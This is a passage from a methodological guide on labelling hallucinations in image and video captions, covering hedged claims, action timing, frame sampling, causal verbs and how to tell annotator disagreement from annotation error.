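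If the model had guessed "Newfoundland" instead, annotators who checked the news post would have had no reason to reject the claim. The SHEEP rule would still count it as a hallucination if nothing in the picture pointed to Newfoundland. Rawte and colleagues report high agreement on whether a caption contained a hallucination, with a chance-corrected score of 0.82. Access to the news posts probably helped, so agreement may be lower in a project that shows annotators only the picture.

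### When annotators know different things

Mickus and colleagues recognized that an annotator's background can determine whether a claim seems inferable. They added no label for such cases and told annotators to follow the general definition of hallucination. Most of the annotators were students at European universities, so they probably recognized some places much more easily than others.

Suppose a photograph shows an ordinary street with a green-bordered blue street sign. A Parisian annotator may recognize the typical design of the city's signs and accept "This is a street in Paris". An annotator from another country may see only a street and mark "Paris" as a hallucination. Both have followed the guidelines, but the Parisian noticed evidence that the other missed.

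A project can handle such differences by having annotators write down the clue they used. Another person then looks up whether streets in Paris have such signs and whether other cities use the same design. If the search confirms the clue, the claim gets the higher level of warrant, even if most annotators didn't recognize it. If the annotator can only write "It feels like Paris", the level does not change.

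Annotators who don't recognize the location should choose "I cannot tell, but someone else might" as their reason for doubt. They can't justify the stronger claim, "The image does not show it," about a country they have never visited. Models may also recognize places that none of the annotators know, so a surprisingly specific location is worth looking up before anyone labels it a guess.

Local knowledge can also weaken a claim. The Eiffel Tower has a half-size replica in Las Vegas and another, about a third of the original's height, in Tianducheng, a Parisian-style development in Hangzhou, China. An annotator from Hangzhou might reasonably hesitate over a picture that a French annotator accepts at once. It seems best to ignore the replicas unless something else in the picture suggests one, such as Chinese shop signs along the whole street.

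A project can reduce how much annotators have to look up by choosing its material carefully. Part of SHEEP consists of answers in which people planted mistakes, and Mickus and colleagues required that annotators be able to find these mistakes without a web search. Developers who want to test how models describe unfamiliar places can't do this, because they need the difficult cases.

### Does the hedge fit the evidence?

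Models often soften a claim with "probably" or "it looks like". Mickus and colleagues give two different accounts of how to label such claims. In the main text of their paper, they write that annotators should not mark expressions of uncertainty as hallucinations, because expressing uncertainty is desirable. In the guidelines, they tell annotators to leave the uncertain phrase itself unmarked, but to judge whether the picture supports the underlying claim.

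Suppose a photograph shows a man on a street, with no sign of his occupation, and the model writes "He might be a teacher." A reader of the main text would expect no mark, but an annotator who follows the guidelines would mark "teacher" and leave "might be" unmarked.

The two instructions are compatible if the main text exempts only the words "might be". But then "He is a teacher" and "He might be a teacher" receive the same mark, so the model gets no credit for its caution. If the whole claim were exempt, though, a model could add "There may be a dog nearby" to every caption without ever being marked wrong.

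A hedge shows the reader how strong the evidence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who hears a sound and is unsure whether it came from a coyote or a human baby. A plain yes or no to "Is it a coyote?" would misstate that person's opinion. Annotators should therefore check whether the wording is as strong as the evidence allows.

| Warrant for "teacher" | "He is a teacher" | "He is probably a teacher" | "He might be a teacher" |
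|---|---|---|---|
| Directly visible or recognized | Fits | Too cautious | Too cautious |
| Strongly implied | Overstated | Fits | Too cautious |
| Plausible | Overstated | Overstated | Fits |
| Mere speculation | Overstated | Overstated | Overstated |
| Ruled out by the picture | False | False | False |

A project that accepts strongly implied claims without a hedge, as SHEEP does in its classroom example, can change "overstated" to "fits" in that row. "Too cautious" should not count as a hallucination. "There might be a man in the picture" is unhelpful when a man is standing in the foreground, but it doesn't describe anything absent from the image.

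The bottom-right label is "overstated" because a caption that singles out one occupation suggests that something in the picture supports it, even though almost any adult might be a teacher. "His occupation is not clear" would be a better description. Hedging also doesn't make a claim acceptable if the picture contradicts it, as in "This might be a dog" about an animal that is plainly a cat.

The easiest way to apply the table is to show annotators the claim without its hedge and ask for its level of warrant. The annotation software can then compare their answer with the original wording. This keeps the useful part of the SHEEP instruction, judging the underlying claim, and adds the comparison it lacks. It also prevents wording such as "is" or "might" from influencing how annotators judge the evidence.

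Guidelines should list which column each common hedge belongs in. "Likely" can go with "probably", and "may", "could" and "possibly" with "might". "Looks" needs a separate rule, because "He looks sad" usually describes an expression, while "He looks like a teacher" is a guess about a fact. Annotators can judge emotion claims by whether the face and posture fit the description, and treat "looks like" in other claims as "probably".

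Annotators have to work out which words a hedge covers. In "The man, possibly a teacher, is waiting for his wife", the word "possibly" applies only to his occupation. The caption still states as fact that he is waiting, that he has a wife and that he is waiting for her.

People often disagree about how strong a clue is, so a small mismatch between a caption's wording and an annotator's rating is weak evidence of a fault in the caption. If one annotator rates a claim as strongly implied and another rates it as plausible, a project could accept both "probably" and "might", and use "overstated" only for wording that is stronger than either rating allows.

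## Judging descriptions of video

Video captions contain many more claims about timing, order and causes than photo captions do, because a video often shows when an action began, what happened next and what made it happen, which a photograph doesn't.

Suppose a 20-second clip shows a man in a kitchen. He opens the fridge and turns around, and a cup falls from the counter. A model's caption reads "The man opens the fridge at 0:12, then turns and knocks over a cup." Annotators may disagree about when he began to open the fridge, the frames given to the model may not show the cup falling, and the clip may not show whether he touched it.

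### When an action starts and ends

Opening a fridge could begin when the hand reaches for the handle, when it grips the handle or when the door moves. Moltisanti, Wray and colleagues (2017), in *Trespassing the Boundaries*, found inconsistent start and end times within and between three datasets filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. One "open door" segment includes the reach, while another in the same dataset begins with the hand already on the handle. Two "cut pepper" segments last 3 and 80 seconds because the first covers a single slice and the second covers picking up the knife and slicing the whole pepper.

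Researchers usually measure agreement by temporal overlap, also known as intersection over union:

overlap = time that both intervals cover ÷ time that at least one of them covers.

Identical intervals score 1, and intervals with no time in common score 0. The score depends heavily on the length of the action. If one annotator marks an action tightly and another leaves half a second of slack at each end, an action of L seconds scores L ÷ (L + 1).

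| Length of the action | Overlap with half a second of slack at each end |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.50 |
| 2 seconds | 0.67 |
| 10 seconds | 0.91 |
| 40 seconds | 0.98 |

Benchmarks often count a model's interval as correct if its overlap with the reference is at least 0.5 or 0.7. At a threshold of 0.7, an interval that is off by half a second at each end is wrong for a 2-second action but correct for a 10-second one. A tolerance in seconds seems fairer for short actions, much as a tolerance set as a fixed share of the axis is fairer for short bars in a chart.

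Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and Gupta (2017), in *What Actions are Needed for Understanding Human Actions in Videos?*, asked crowd workers to mark again where actions started and ended in two datasets. The average overlap with the original labels was 72.5% for Charades, which contains home videos, and 58.7% for MultiTHUMOS, which contains sports videos. In Charades, the median difference was 0.9 seconds at the start and 1.4 seconds at the end. When the researchers ignored everything within a third of the action's length of each boundary, the overlap rose only to 79.8%, so some workers may have marked a different part of the video.

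A written rule can reduce the disagreement. Moltisanti and colleagues proposed marking an action from the last movement it requires, such as reaching for the fridge handle, until the person achieves the goal, here an open door. With this rule, the average overlap between annotators rose from 0.63 to 0.83. University students applied it without help, but only a quarter of the crowd workers answered the test questions about it correctly, and agreement among crowd workers improved only marginally. A guideline author should therefore test such a rule on the people who will use it.

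The rule doesn't settle whether slicing a tomato is one action or several. Shou, Lei and colleagues (2021) met this problem in *Generic Event Boundary Detection* when they asked people to divide videos into events. A long jump can be a single event, a run followed by a jump and a landing, or a series of footsteps. The researchers told annotators to go "1 level deeper" than the event that the whole video shows, and gave examples but no exact definition. Five people divided each video. Their divisions usually showed at most two or three variations in level of detail, and the researchers considered all of them correct. A caption such as "He cuts the pepper five times" needs a stated unit, as a count of objects does.

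Annotators for *TimeLens* (2025) checked Charades-STA, a benchmark in which a model has to find the moment in a video that a sentence describes, and judged that 34.9% of its samples had inaccurate times. Correcting the labels changed the ranking of models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below some open models on the original labels but well above them on the corrected ones.

Some of these differences come from a convention rather than carelessness. *Towards Agentic Video Corpus Moment Retrieval* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the intervals in Charades-STA with those that five people per sentence had marked for *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval* (2020). The median length was 7.1 seconds in Charades-STA and 4.2 seconds for the annotators. The benchmark's intervals are longer because it takes its times from action labels that include a few seconds before and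 after the action.

| Intervals marked by one annotator | Overlap of at least 0.5 with the benchmark | Overlap of at least 0.5 with the other annotators |
|---|---|---|
| As marked | 44.0% | 67.2% |
| With 2 seconds added at each end | 73.7% | 51.6% |

An annotator who adds the margin agrees more with the benchmark and less with other people. A model trained on Charades-STA can also learn to add the margin, which may partly explain why the ranking changed. Before calling an old interval an annotation error, a reviewer should find out what the original annotators had to include.

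Teams with a detailed protocol can reach much higher agreement. In *AskStream* (2026), two annotators independently marked when it became appropriate for a model to ask a question or give an answer. Their overlap was 0.96 to 0.97, and their boundaries differed by less than 0.3 seconds on average. *ENIGMA-360* (2026) reports 0.90 for actions in industrial settings. Most of the differences came from actions that ended gradually, such as a hand slowly drawing back after tightening a screw.

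A lower score does not always mean worse work. *HAPACT* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.70 for physical impacts in films, but these impacts last only about five frames on average. Adding one frame at each end of a five-frame interval lowers the overlap to 0.71. A high score can also be misleading. *Event-STVG* (2026) reports an average of 0.90 and a median of 1.00, but the reviewers could see the original interval while they chose their own, so they may have just accepted it, as people may have done with the kitchen items.

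For a caption, annotators can record a range of defensible times for an event's boundaries instead of one exact time. Suppose the man reaches for the fridge at 11.2 seconds, the door starts to move at 12.3 and is fully open at 13.5, and his hand leaves the handle at 14.0. The cup falls at 15.2.

| Claim | What the range allows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "He opens the fridge at 0:12" | A start from 11.2 to 12.3 | True |
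| "He opens the fridge at 0:17" | The same | False |
| "Opening it takes him over two seconds" | Anything from 1.2 to 2.8 seconds | Open |
| "He opens the fridge before the cup falls" | An end at 14.0 at the latest | True |

As with trends in a chart, a claim about order can be certain even when annotators disagree about exactly when each action starts and ends. Annotators could settle the claim about duration only if the guidelines defined when opening a fridge starts and ends.

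### What happened between the frames

Annotators usually watch the whole clip, while most models receive only selected frames. In *VidOmni-Bench* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), five models captioned 500 videos that lasted from 4 seconds to 90 minutes. The models received one or two frames per second, and most had a limit on the total number of frames. One model's limit was 32 frames, which would be nearly three minutes apart if spread evenly over a 90-minute video.

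If an event lasts d seconds and the frames are g seconds apart, the chance that the whole event falls between two frames is

1 − d ÷ g,

provided that d is smaller than g and the event is equally likely to start at any moment. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a kitchen counter. With one frame per second, the chance that no frame shows the fall is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

| Frames the model receives | Chance that no frame shows the fall |
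|---|---|
| 2 per second | 20% |
| 1 per second | 60% |
| 1 every 5 seconds | 92% |
| 32 in 90 minutes | 99.8% |

Even at two frames per second, the model gets at most one frame of the fall, and a single frame of a cup in midair doesn't show what made it fall. But missing frames don't explain every error. When Kim and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-32B between 1 and 10 frames per second, it did not consistently improve at finding false sentences in captions.

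Frames can also establish an event that none of them shows. If a lamp is off in one frame and lit in the next, it came on in between. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvOrderBench*, built a benchmark around such inferences. It contains 2,316 sets of four or six frames from real videos, each with a question about which of two actions happened first. Their annotators followed these rules:

- **An action is established** if the frames show it, or if they show a change that only this action could produce. The final state alone is not enough, because the lamp may have been on before the video started.
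- **An order is established** only if both actions are established and one is complete before the other occurs. If the lamp and a notebook change between the same two frames, the answer is "unclear".
- **A plausible order is not enough.** Shoes resting on a folded garment suggest that the folding came first, but someone could have lifted the shoes and put them back.
- **A state continues between two frames** unless a frame shows otherwise. Without this assumption, the lamp could have gone on and off several times, and hardly any claim could be true.

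Two annotators who independently applied these rules to 128 sets agreed on every label for 125 of them. However, they judged two named actions at a time, and captions are rarely that simple.

Now suppose the full clip shows the man's elbow hitting the cup, but the model received only one frame per second. The cup is on the counter in the frame at 0:15 and broken on the floor in the frame at 0:16.

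| Claim | Judged against the whole clip | Judged against the model's frames |
|---|---|---|
| "The cup fell" | True | Supported by the change between frames |
| "His elbow hit the cup" | True | A correct guess |
| "His hand hit the cup" | False | A wrong guess |

Whether the correct guess about the elbow is a hallucination depends on what the label measures. Like the lucky guess about the blurred dog, it should count as true in a truthfulness score but be penalized in a score for guessing.

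Guesses about a gap can be fairly good. Feng and colleagues examined cases where models named an order that the frames did not establish. Among answers that stayed the same when the researchers swapped the options, 58% to 84% matched the actual order, depending on the model. Without images, the models did no better than chance. The frames therefore contained clues, and "probably" would have suited some of these answers, but the benchmark accepted only "unclear".

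Many models named an order anyway, even though their instructions told them to answer "unclear" unless the images established one.

| Model | Correct order when the frames establish it | "Unclear" when they do not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning | 95.0% | 83.3% |
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.6% | 32.9% |

MiniCPM-V4.7 looks almost as good as GPT-6.1 Sol on questions that always have an answer. The difference appears only when "unclear" can be correct. Models were most cautious when the frames showed neither action. When the frames showed only one, many models said which came first, and several tended to choose the visible action. Annotators should therefore check claims about order especially carefully when the model's frames show only one action.

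A project that wants to measure both truthfulness and guessing should save the exact frames and their times, and ask some people to judge the clip and others to judge the frames. Someone who has watched the elbow hit the cup can't easily ignore it when judging the frames. Feng and colleagues took a similar precaution by giving reviewers only one type of frame set at a time, so they couldn't use evidence from another set taken from the same video.

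The full clip can have gaps too. If a film cuts from a man raising his arm to a broken cup, rewatching it won't show what happened in between. Annotators can treat a claim that the man broke the cup like a claim about something outside the frame of a photograph, and ask what the visible part implies.

### Whether one event caused another

In the 1940s, the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte showed people displays in which square A moved until it reached square B and stopped, and B immediately moved away. People reported seeing A launch B, even though neither shape had pushed the other. When B started moving about a fifth of a second after A stopped, most people saw two separate movements.

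An annotator can thus have a vivid and sincere impression of a cause when the video shows only two well-timed movements. The impression also depends on timing differences of a fraction of a second. Frames taken once per second can't distinguish an immediate launch from a movement that started too late to look like one, so a model given these frames has to infer the cause from other clues. Annotators should watch the moment at normal speed, then step through it frame by frame to look for contact.

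"The cup fell after he turned" is a claim about order. "He knocked the cup over" adds that he made it fall, and normally that his body or something he was holding struck it. The evidence can support the claim about order without settling the cause.

| What the clip shows | "The cup fell after he turned" | "He knocked the cup over" |
|---|---|---|
| He turns, and his elbow hits the cup, which tips at once | True | True |
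| He turns and backs into the counter, hiding the cup, which next appears on the floor | True | Open, strong warrant |
| He turns at the far end of the counter, and the cup tips two seconds later | True | Open, no warrant |
| He turns, and then a cat pushes the cup off | True | False |

To choose between these labels, the annotator can ask whether the cup would have stayed up if the man had stood still. When his elbow hits the cup, there is no other ordinary explanation for the fall. When his body hides the cup, someone else could have moved it, but his position makes him the likeliest cause. The man at the far end of the counter may have jolted it, but nothing in the clip suggests that he did.

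Captions often state a cause without the word "because". Verbs such as "knock", "break", "wake" and "startle" imply a cause, which people can easily overlook when they split captions into claims. "The noise woke the baby" contains at least three claims: there was a noise, the baby woke up, and the noise was the reason. A clip without sound may support only the claim that the baby woke up. A caption that says a man knocked a cup over on purpose also makes a claim about intent, which has to be judged separately.

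### How video benchmarks label doubtful cases

*Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026), a survey of hallucination in video models, describes benchmarks that test for misordered events, wrong durations and miscounted repeated actions. Fewer benchmarks test claims about causes.

*VERHallu* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses clips from the *Mr. Bean* comedies because the events in them are hard to guess from general expectations. For 1,511 pairs of events, annotators labeled one event as the cause of the other (135 pairs), as its effect (138) or as neither (1,238). They had no label for pairs where they couldn't tell. If a third annotator could not resolve a disagreement, the researchers discarded the item, so the published labels don't record these unresolved cases.

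In another part of the benchmark, the researchers asked about an event after swapping in a video that did not contain it, and included "unable to judge" among the possible answers. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.999, compared with 0.858 for relations between events. But recognizing that an event is missing entirely is much easier than deciding whether a visible event had a particular cause.

Kim and colleagues had annotators label every sentence of a caption "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Unknown". The annotators then marked the wrong words in incorrect sentences and chose from ten types of error, including "Order" and "Causality". The example for causality is a caption that says people opening umbrellas caused the rain. Annotators can reject that claim without watching the video, so the example gives them little help with the cup.

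Their rule for misplaced events is more useful. If a caption describes something that happens at a different time in the video, annotators label it an error of order, not an invention. For the kitchen clip, "He opens the fridge at 0:17" would be an error of order, while "He opens the oven" would be an invention. The rule requires annotators to search the rest of the video before they call an event invented. In a sample of 30 videos, checking a sentence required watching an average of 54% of the video, so annotators who jump to the time in the caption will miss evidence.

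*TimeBlind* (2026) tests models on events, on attributes such as speed and force, and on what it calls structural event logic. The researchers kept an item only if both reviewers accepted all its parts.

| Benchmark | What happens to doubtful cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | "Unclear" is a correct answer | All labels identical for 97.7% of frame sets |
| Zhang and colleagues (*VERHallu*), relations | No label for doubt; unresolved items discarded | 0.858, corrected for chance |
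| *TimeBlind* | Item discarded unless both reviewers accept it | 0.835, corrected for chance |
| Kim and colleagues | "Unknown", later excluded | 0.50, corrected for chance |

The scores are not directly comparable because the tasks differ, but the task with the lowest score is probably closest to ordinary caption checking. Kim and colleagues had annotators judge long machine-written sentences about videos of up to 90 minutes, then resolved the disputed labels themselves.

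None of these four schemes records whether a claim is unsettled because of a cut, a contact hidden from view or a vague verb. For video, the form where annotators give their reason for doubt could include the option "It happened between shots". It should also have separate questions for order and cause, so that an annotator who is sure the cup fell after the man turned can say so without deciding whether he knocked it over.

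## Telling disagreement from error

Clear guidelines reduce disagreement but do not end it. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026, *In the Eye of the Beholder*) showed five people a photograph of a dog playing with a football and asked whether it established that the dog was happy. Two said yes, because a dog at play is most likely happy. Three said the picture could not settle what a dog feels. Each person had given the same answer earlier, after reading a description of the scene instead of seeing it.

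Suppose a caption also mentions the dog's collar, which is half buried in its fur, and one annotator marks "collar" as a hallucination. After a second look, the annotator sees the collar and withdraws the label. The label was an annotation error, which is a label that its own annotator would withdraw or that the guidelines and the image rule out. The disagreement about happiness is human label variation, because each annotator has a defensible reason for their label and would keep it after a second look.

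Both halves of the definition of error are necessary. An annotator who has misremembered a rule may keep defending a wrong label until a colleague points to the rule. Annotators also give up good labels, for instance because everyone else chose another one, so a second look is a fair test only if nobody is pressing them to agree.

### What a split vote can show

Many projects record only the votes. Suppose five annotators answer a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, and each of them errs 10% of the time, independently of the others. They split 3 to 2 when exactly two or exactly three of them err. There are ten possible pairs and ten possible trios, so the probability is

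10 × 0.1² × 0.9³ + 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.073 + 0.008 = 0.081,

or about 8%. For any error rate p, the formula simplifies to 10p²(1 − p)².

| Error rate of each annotator | All agree | 4 to 1 | 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 20% | 2% |
| 10% | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 20% | 33% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% (guessing) | 6% | 31% | 63% |

If a large project finds 3–2 splits on 20% of its items, independent errors at a uniform rate of 10% cannot explain them, and the votes alone are not enough to identify the cause. Annotators may err more often, since a uniform rate of 17% would produce that many splits. Errors may also be concentrated on hard items. If annotators never err on three-quarters of the items and err 40% of the time on the rest, the average rate is still 10%, but 14% of items split 3 to 2. Many items may also have two defensible answers.

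A majority vote is useful when the question has a correct answer. With an error rate of 10%, the same calculation shows that the majority in a 3–2 split is right nine times out of ten. If the image does not settle the answer, as with whether the dog is happy, taking the majority's side would only hide the other view.

### Agreement in SHEEP

Mickus and colleagues had three annotators check each answer in SHEEP. To measure whether they agreed that an answer contained any hallucination at all, the researchers used a "free-marginal" version of Krippendorff's alpha. With two labels, it is

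alpha = 1 − 2 × (share of annotator pairs that disagree).

Two people who choose at random disagree half the time and score 0. The last two columns of the table follow from the published scores. When one of three annotators disagrees with the other two, two of the three pairs disagree, so the share of answers with a disagreement is 1.5 times the share of disagreeing pairs.

| Answers | Alpha | Pairs that agree | Answers with a dissenter |
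|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs chosen at random | 0.41 | 70.5% | 44% |
| Model outputs preselected by an AI model | 0.46 | 73% | 41% |
| Written by people, with planted mistakes | 0.57 | 78.5% | 32% |

If independent errors were the only cause, each annotator would have to be wrong about 18% of the time on the random outputs and 12% of the time on the human-written answers. But the same pool of annotators judged all three sets, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the gap. The planted mistakes had to be discoverable from the image, which excludes many doubtful claims of the kind common in ordinary model outputs. High agreement on planted mistakes is therefore weak evidence that labels for ordinary captions are reliable.

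The agreement score also depends on the measure used. The standard version of alpha estimates chance agreement from how often annotators use each label. If 90% of the labels are "no hallucination" and 10% of pairs disagree, the standard version gives about 0.44, while the free-marginal version gives 0.80. Mickus and colleagues chose the free-marginal version because their three sets were designed to contain different shares of hallucinations. A reader comparing scores from two projects needs to check which version each one used.

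Scores can also differ between groups of annotators. On the model outputs, alpha was 0.32 for French and 0.50 for Chinese. Different people judged each language, and the wording of the answers differed, so the scores alone don't show how much of the gap comes from the annotators and how much from the text.

### The same claims judged from text and from images

VariNLI-VE, the dataset by Riedler and colleagues that includes the happy dog example, records annotators' reasons and confidence as well as their votes. Its 225 items come from a text inference dataset, where the task is to judge whether a short description shows that another sentence is true. The descriptions are photo captions, so the researchers could replace each one with its photo.

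The same five annotators judged both versions of each item, always the text version first and never consecutively. Each time, they chose entailment, neutral or contradiction, explained the choice in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. This produced 2,250 annotations. Every text item was originally labeled neutral, so the photographs could plausibly settle many of the doubts.

The researchers measured disagreement with entropy,

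H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of annotators who chose each label. Entropy is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.72 for 4 to 1, 0.97 for 3 to 2, and at most 1.52, when the vote is 2–2–1. The mean was 0.47 for text and 0.54 for images. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.15, so the photographs may have made no difference to the overall amount of disagreement. When the researchers left out the judgments of three annotators who were also authors, the difference shrank to 0.002.

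Individual items changed far more than the averages.

| Change from text to image | Items |
|---|---|
| Less disagreement | 63 |
| More disagreement | 85 |
| Same amount, different mix of labels | 22 |
| All five switched to the same new label | 27 |
| No change in the votes | 28 |

Riedler and colleagues call the first three groups, 170 items or 75.6%, "restructured". That percentage is hard to interpret because nobody judged the same version twice, and a single changed vote is enough for an item to count. If five annotators answered the same yes-or-no questions in two rounds, each making independent errors 10% of the time, the amount of disagreement would differ between rounds for about 54% of items. The size of the changes is better evidence that the photographs mattered. On average, 2.4 of the five votes moved to a different label, compared with about 0.65 expected from such errors. The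 majority label also changed for 51.1% of the items.

Photographs can add disagreement by giving people more to look at. In one example, five annotators judged the statement that a hunter was posing with his dog. When they had only a text that mentioned a man, a gun and a dog, all five answered "neutral". With the photograph, two stayed neutral, two chose contradiction because the man was shooting rather than posing, and one chose entailment because he was hunting. The statement combines at least three claims: that the man is a hunter, that he is posing and that the dog is his. The annotators who chose contradiction and the one who chose entailment were judging different claims, so some of this disagreement would probably disappear if annotators labeled each claim separately.

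Another claim was that two snarling dogs in a photograph were pit bulls. Two annotators accepted the breed, two rejected it and one could not tell. Someone who knows dogs might be able to correct one side, so an even split among confident annotators does not prove that both answers are defensible.

Confidence fell only slightly as disagreement rose.

| Votes | Text items | Mean confidence, text | Image items | Mean confidence, images |
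|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 105 | 5.39 | 92 | 5.41 |
| 4–1 | 68 | 4.94 | 68 | 5.00 |
| 3–2 | 39 | 4.67 | 46 | 4.76 |
| 3–1–1 | 9 | 4.82 | 11 | 4.69 |
| 2–2–1 | 4 | 4.75 | 8 | 4.62 |

The 3–2 splits make up 17% of the text items and 20% of the image items, about twice the 8% in the calculation above. With three labels, independent errors at a 10% rate would produce even fewer such splits, about 4% if the errors fell evenly on the two wrong labels. The annotators on these items were also fairly confident, so it is unlikely that most were guessing. Their confidence doesn't make their labels defensible, though, since the annotator who overlooked the dog's collar may also have been completely confident.

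The annotators' explanations revealed changes that their votes did not. For the 170 restructured items, one researcher compared each annotator's explanation for the text with their explanation for the image, a total of 850 pairs. A second researcher checked 101 of these pairs and agreed with the first on 89.1%.

| Label | Reason | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | 414 |
| Same | Similar | 234 |
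| Same | Changed | 157 |
| Changed | Similar | 14 |

The remaining 31 pairs were unclear. Among the classified pairs with the same label, 40% had a new reason. One annotator twice labeled a claim about a girl and her parents a contradiction, first because the text described her playing rather than learning something, then because her parents were not in the picture. The second reason is weak, since the parents could be outside the frame. A guideline author who saw only the two identical labels would have no cause to check the annotator's reasons.

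In 14 pairs, the label changed but the reason was similar. For example, one annotator first labeled a claim about Colorado "neutral" because the people could be there, then "contradiction" because nothing in the photograph showed that they were. Riedler and colleagues suggest that people may draw the line between these labels differently. But their guidelines reserve "contradiction" for claims that are definitely false, so the second label is an error under the definition used here. The same error is easy to make in hallucination projects, which often use one label for both "not supported" and "false".

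### When annotators agree and are wrong

Unanimous votes can be wrong because annotators share expectations. Several annotators may accept that a man is a woman's boss for the same bad reason, or accept "cup" because the caption proposed it. Because their errors are not independent, adding more annotators with the same expectation raises agreement without making the labels more accurate.

AI annotators have the same weakness. *HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to mark hallucinated words in answers from six vision-language models. The two marked exactly the same words, or none, in 83.34% of the answers, and the researchers kept those labels. People reviewed the rest, concentrating on the disputed words where the two sets of labels partly overlapped. This saves a lot of work, but a hallucination that both models miss goes into the dataset without review.

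Such shared errors are plausible because both models received the same instructions and reference answer. The researchers also audited 300 answers with overlapping hallucination labels and found five questions unsuitable for the task. This result is reassuring about the words both models marked, but the audit does little to reveal hallucinations that both missed. An audit should therefore include a random sample of answers in which neither model marked a hallucination.

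When people label ambiguous videos with suggestions from an AI model, their agreement may rise because they mark the start and end of events more consistently, or because they give up real differences in how they interpret the events. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) therefore measures variation in timing separately from variation in labels. For the kitchen clip, it would be an improvement if annotators came to agree within half a second on when the fridge opened, but a loss if they all accepted "he knocked over the cup" because a model had suggested it.

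### Repeat the item and ask for reasons

To find out why annotators disagree, a project can take five steps: repeat the item, collect reasons, let annotators validate their own and others' reasons, have them discuss the remaining disagreements, and adjudicate. The later steps take more work, so fewer items should reach them.

Annotators should label some items a second time a few weeks later, with the repeats mixed in among new items and the earlier answers hidden. If an annotator marked a collar as a hallucination in March and accepts it in April, the first label was probably a mistake. If the object is a vessel halfway between a vase and a bowl, a changed label may only reflect the vagueness of the word used to describe it.

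Annotators also learn in the meantime. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares the labels that each person gave to the same texts before and after the main work. A changed label can mean that the annotator now understands the task better, so the two labels shouldn't be treated as equally good guesses.

An annotator can give an item the same label every time and still be wrong, since some people are consistently strict or lenient. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) presents a statistical method that separates the effects of difficult items, individual annotators and the relations between particular annotators. In its case study, lasting differences between annotators and stable patterns of agreement among them mattered more than ambiguous items. Having an annotator label an item again can show whether the first label was a slip or part of a consistent tendency, but it cannot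 show whether that tendency comes from a defensible standard or a misunderstood rule.

A project should not judge annotators only by how often they disagree with others, because an annotator who received the blurriest photographs would seem careless. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018) explains that disagreement can come from the item, the annotator or the label scheme, and that a poor item or scheme makes good annotators look worse. Its method therefore gives less weight to disagreement on unclear items and labels when scoring an annotator.

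The second step is to ask why annotators disagree. Bhattacharya and colleagues gave crowd workers nine reasons to choose from: ambiguity, synonyms, level of detail, careless answers, a low-quality image, an answer that is not in the image, an invalid question, difficulty and subjectivity.

The mix of reasons depended on the source of the images. Workers cited low quality for 23.8% of the questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs, but for only 2.6% of those written by sighted people. They cited difficulty about four times as often for the sighted people's questions, roughly 12% against 3%. A project should therefore collect reasons for its own images instead of borrowing the proportions from another dataset.

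These workers were explaining other people's answers, so they had to guess. Riedler and colleagues asked annotators for a reason when they chose the label, which is better because annotators may not remember it later. Asking them to mark the relevant part of the picture also helps. *VQA Therapy* (2023) links the reasons for differing answers to whether the answers refer to the same part of an image. If two annotators mark different dogs, they have judged different things, and neither is necessarily wrong.

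A confidence rating cannot replace an annotator's reason for an answer. *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement* (Lan, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) used a dataset in which ten people answered each question about an image and rated their confidence as "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers scored these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0.01. In one sample, the third of the questions on which people were most confident had an average confidence of 0.98, yet the ten people still gave an average of 3.06 different answers per question. Some of these answers were probably synonyms, a harmless difference that a reason would reveal.

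### Judging one's own reasons, and other people's

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, built the third step into a dataset called VariErr. It covers text inference, and the 500 items came from a collection of cases on which people had already disagreed. Four annotators worked in two rounds:

1. **Label and explain.** Each annotator chose one or more of the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction, and wrote one sentence to explain each choice. This produced 1,933 explanations. Answers of "I don't know" did not go on to the next round.
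2. **Wait.** At least a month passed for every annotator, so they may have forgotten some of what they had written.
3. **Judge the explanations.** All four annotators saw every explanation for an item, including their own, without names. For each one, they answered whether it made sense for the label: "yes", "no" or "I don't know". That made 7,732 judgments.
4. **Identify errors.** A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it upheld their own explanation for it.

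One text says that a newspaper price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". The claim to be judged is that these papers can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Explanation in brief | Its author, in the second round | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | $5 for a piece of newspaper | Withdrew it | All rejected it |
| Contradiction | The text gives 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Withdrew it | Two accepted it, one rejected it |
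| Neutral (first annotator) | The text gives only the low end of the price | Upheld it | All accepted it |
| Neutral (second annotator) | The text does not give the maximum price | Upheld it | All accepted it |

The labels entailment and contradiction are therefore errors. The person who chose contradiction was right to give it up, since a lowest price does not exclude a higher one. Two colleagues still found the case for contradiction convincing, so a panel of peers would have kept that label.

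Across the dataset, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the researchers removed explanations that the annotators who wrote them did not uphold. It reached 0.69 when they kept only those that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. These scores are versions of Krippendorff's alpha that give partial credit when two annotators choose overlapping sets of labels. Some of the increase comes from the method itself, because removing unpopular labels is bound to raise agreement. More importantly, some variation remained after both steps. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50 after self-validation and 1.28 after peer validation.

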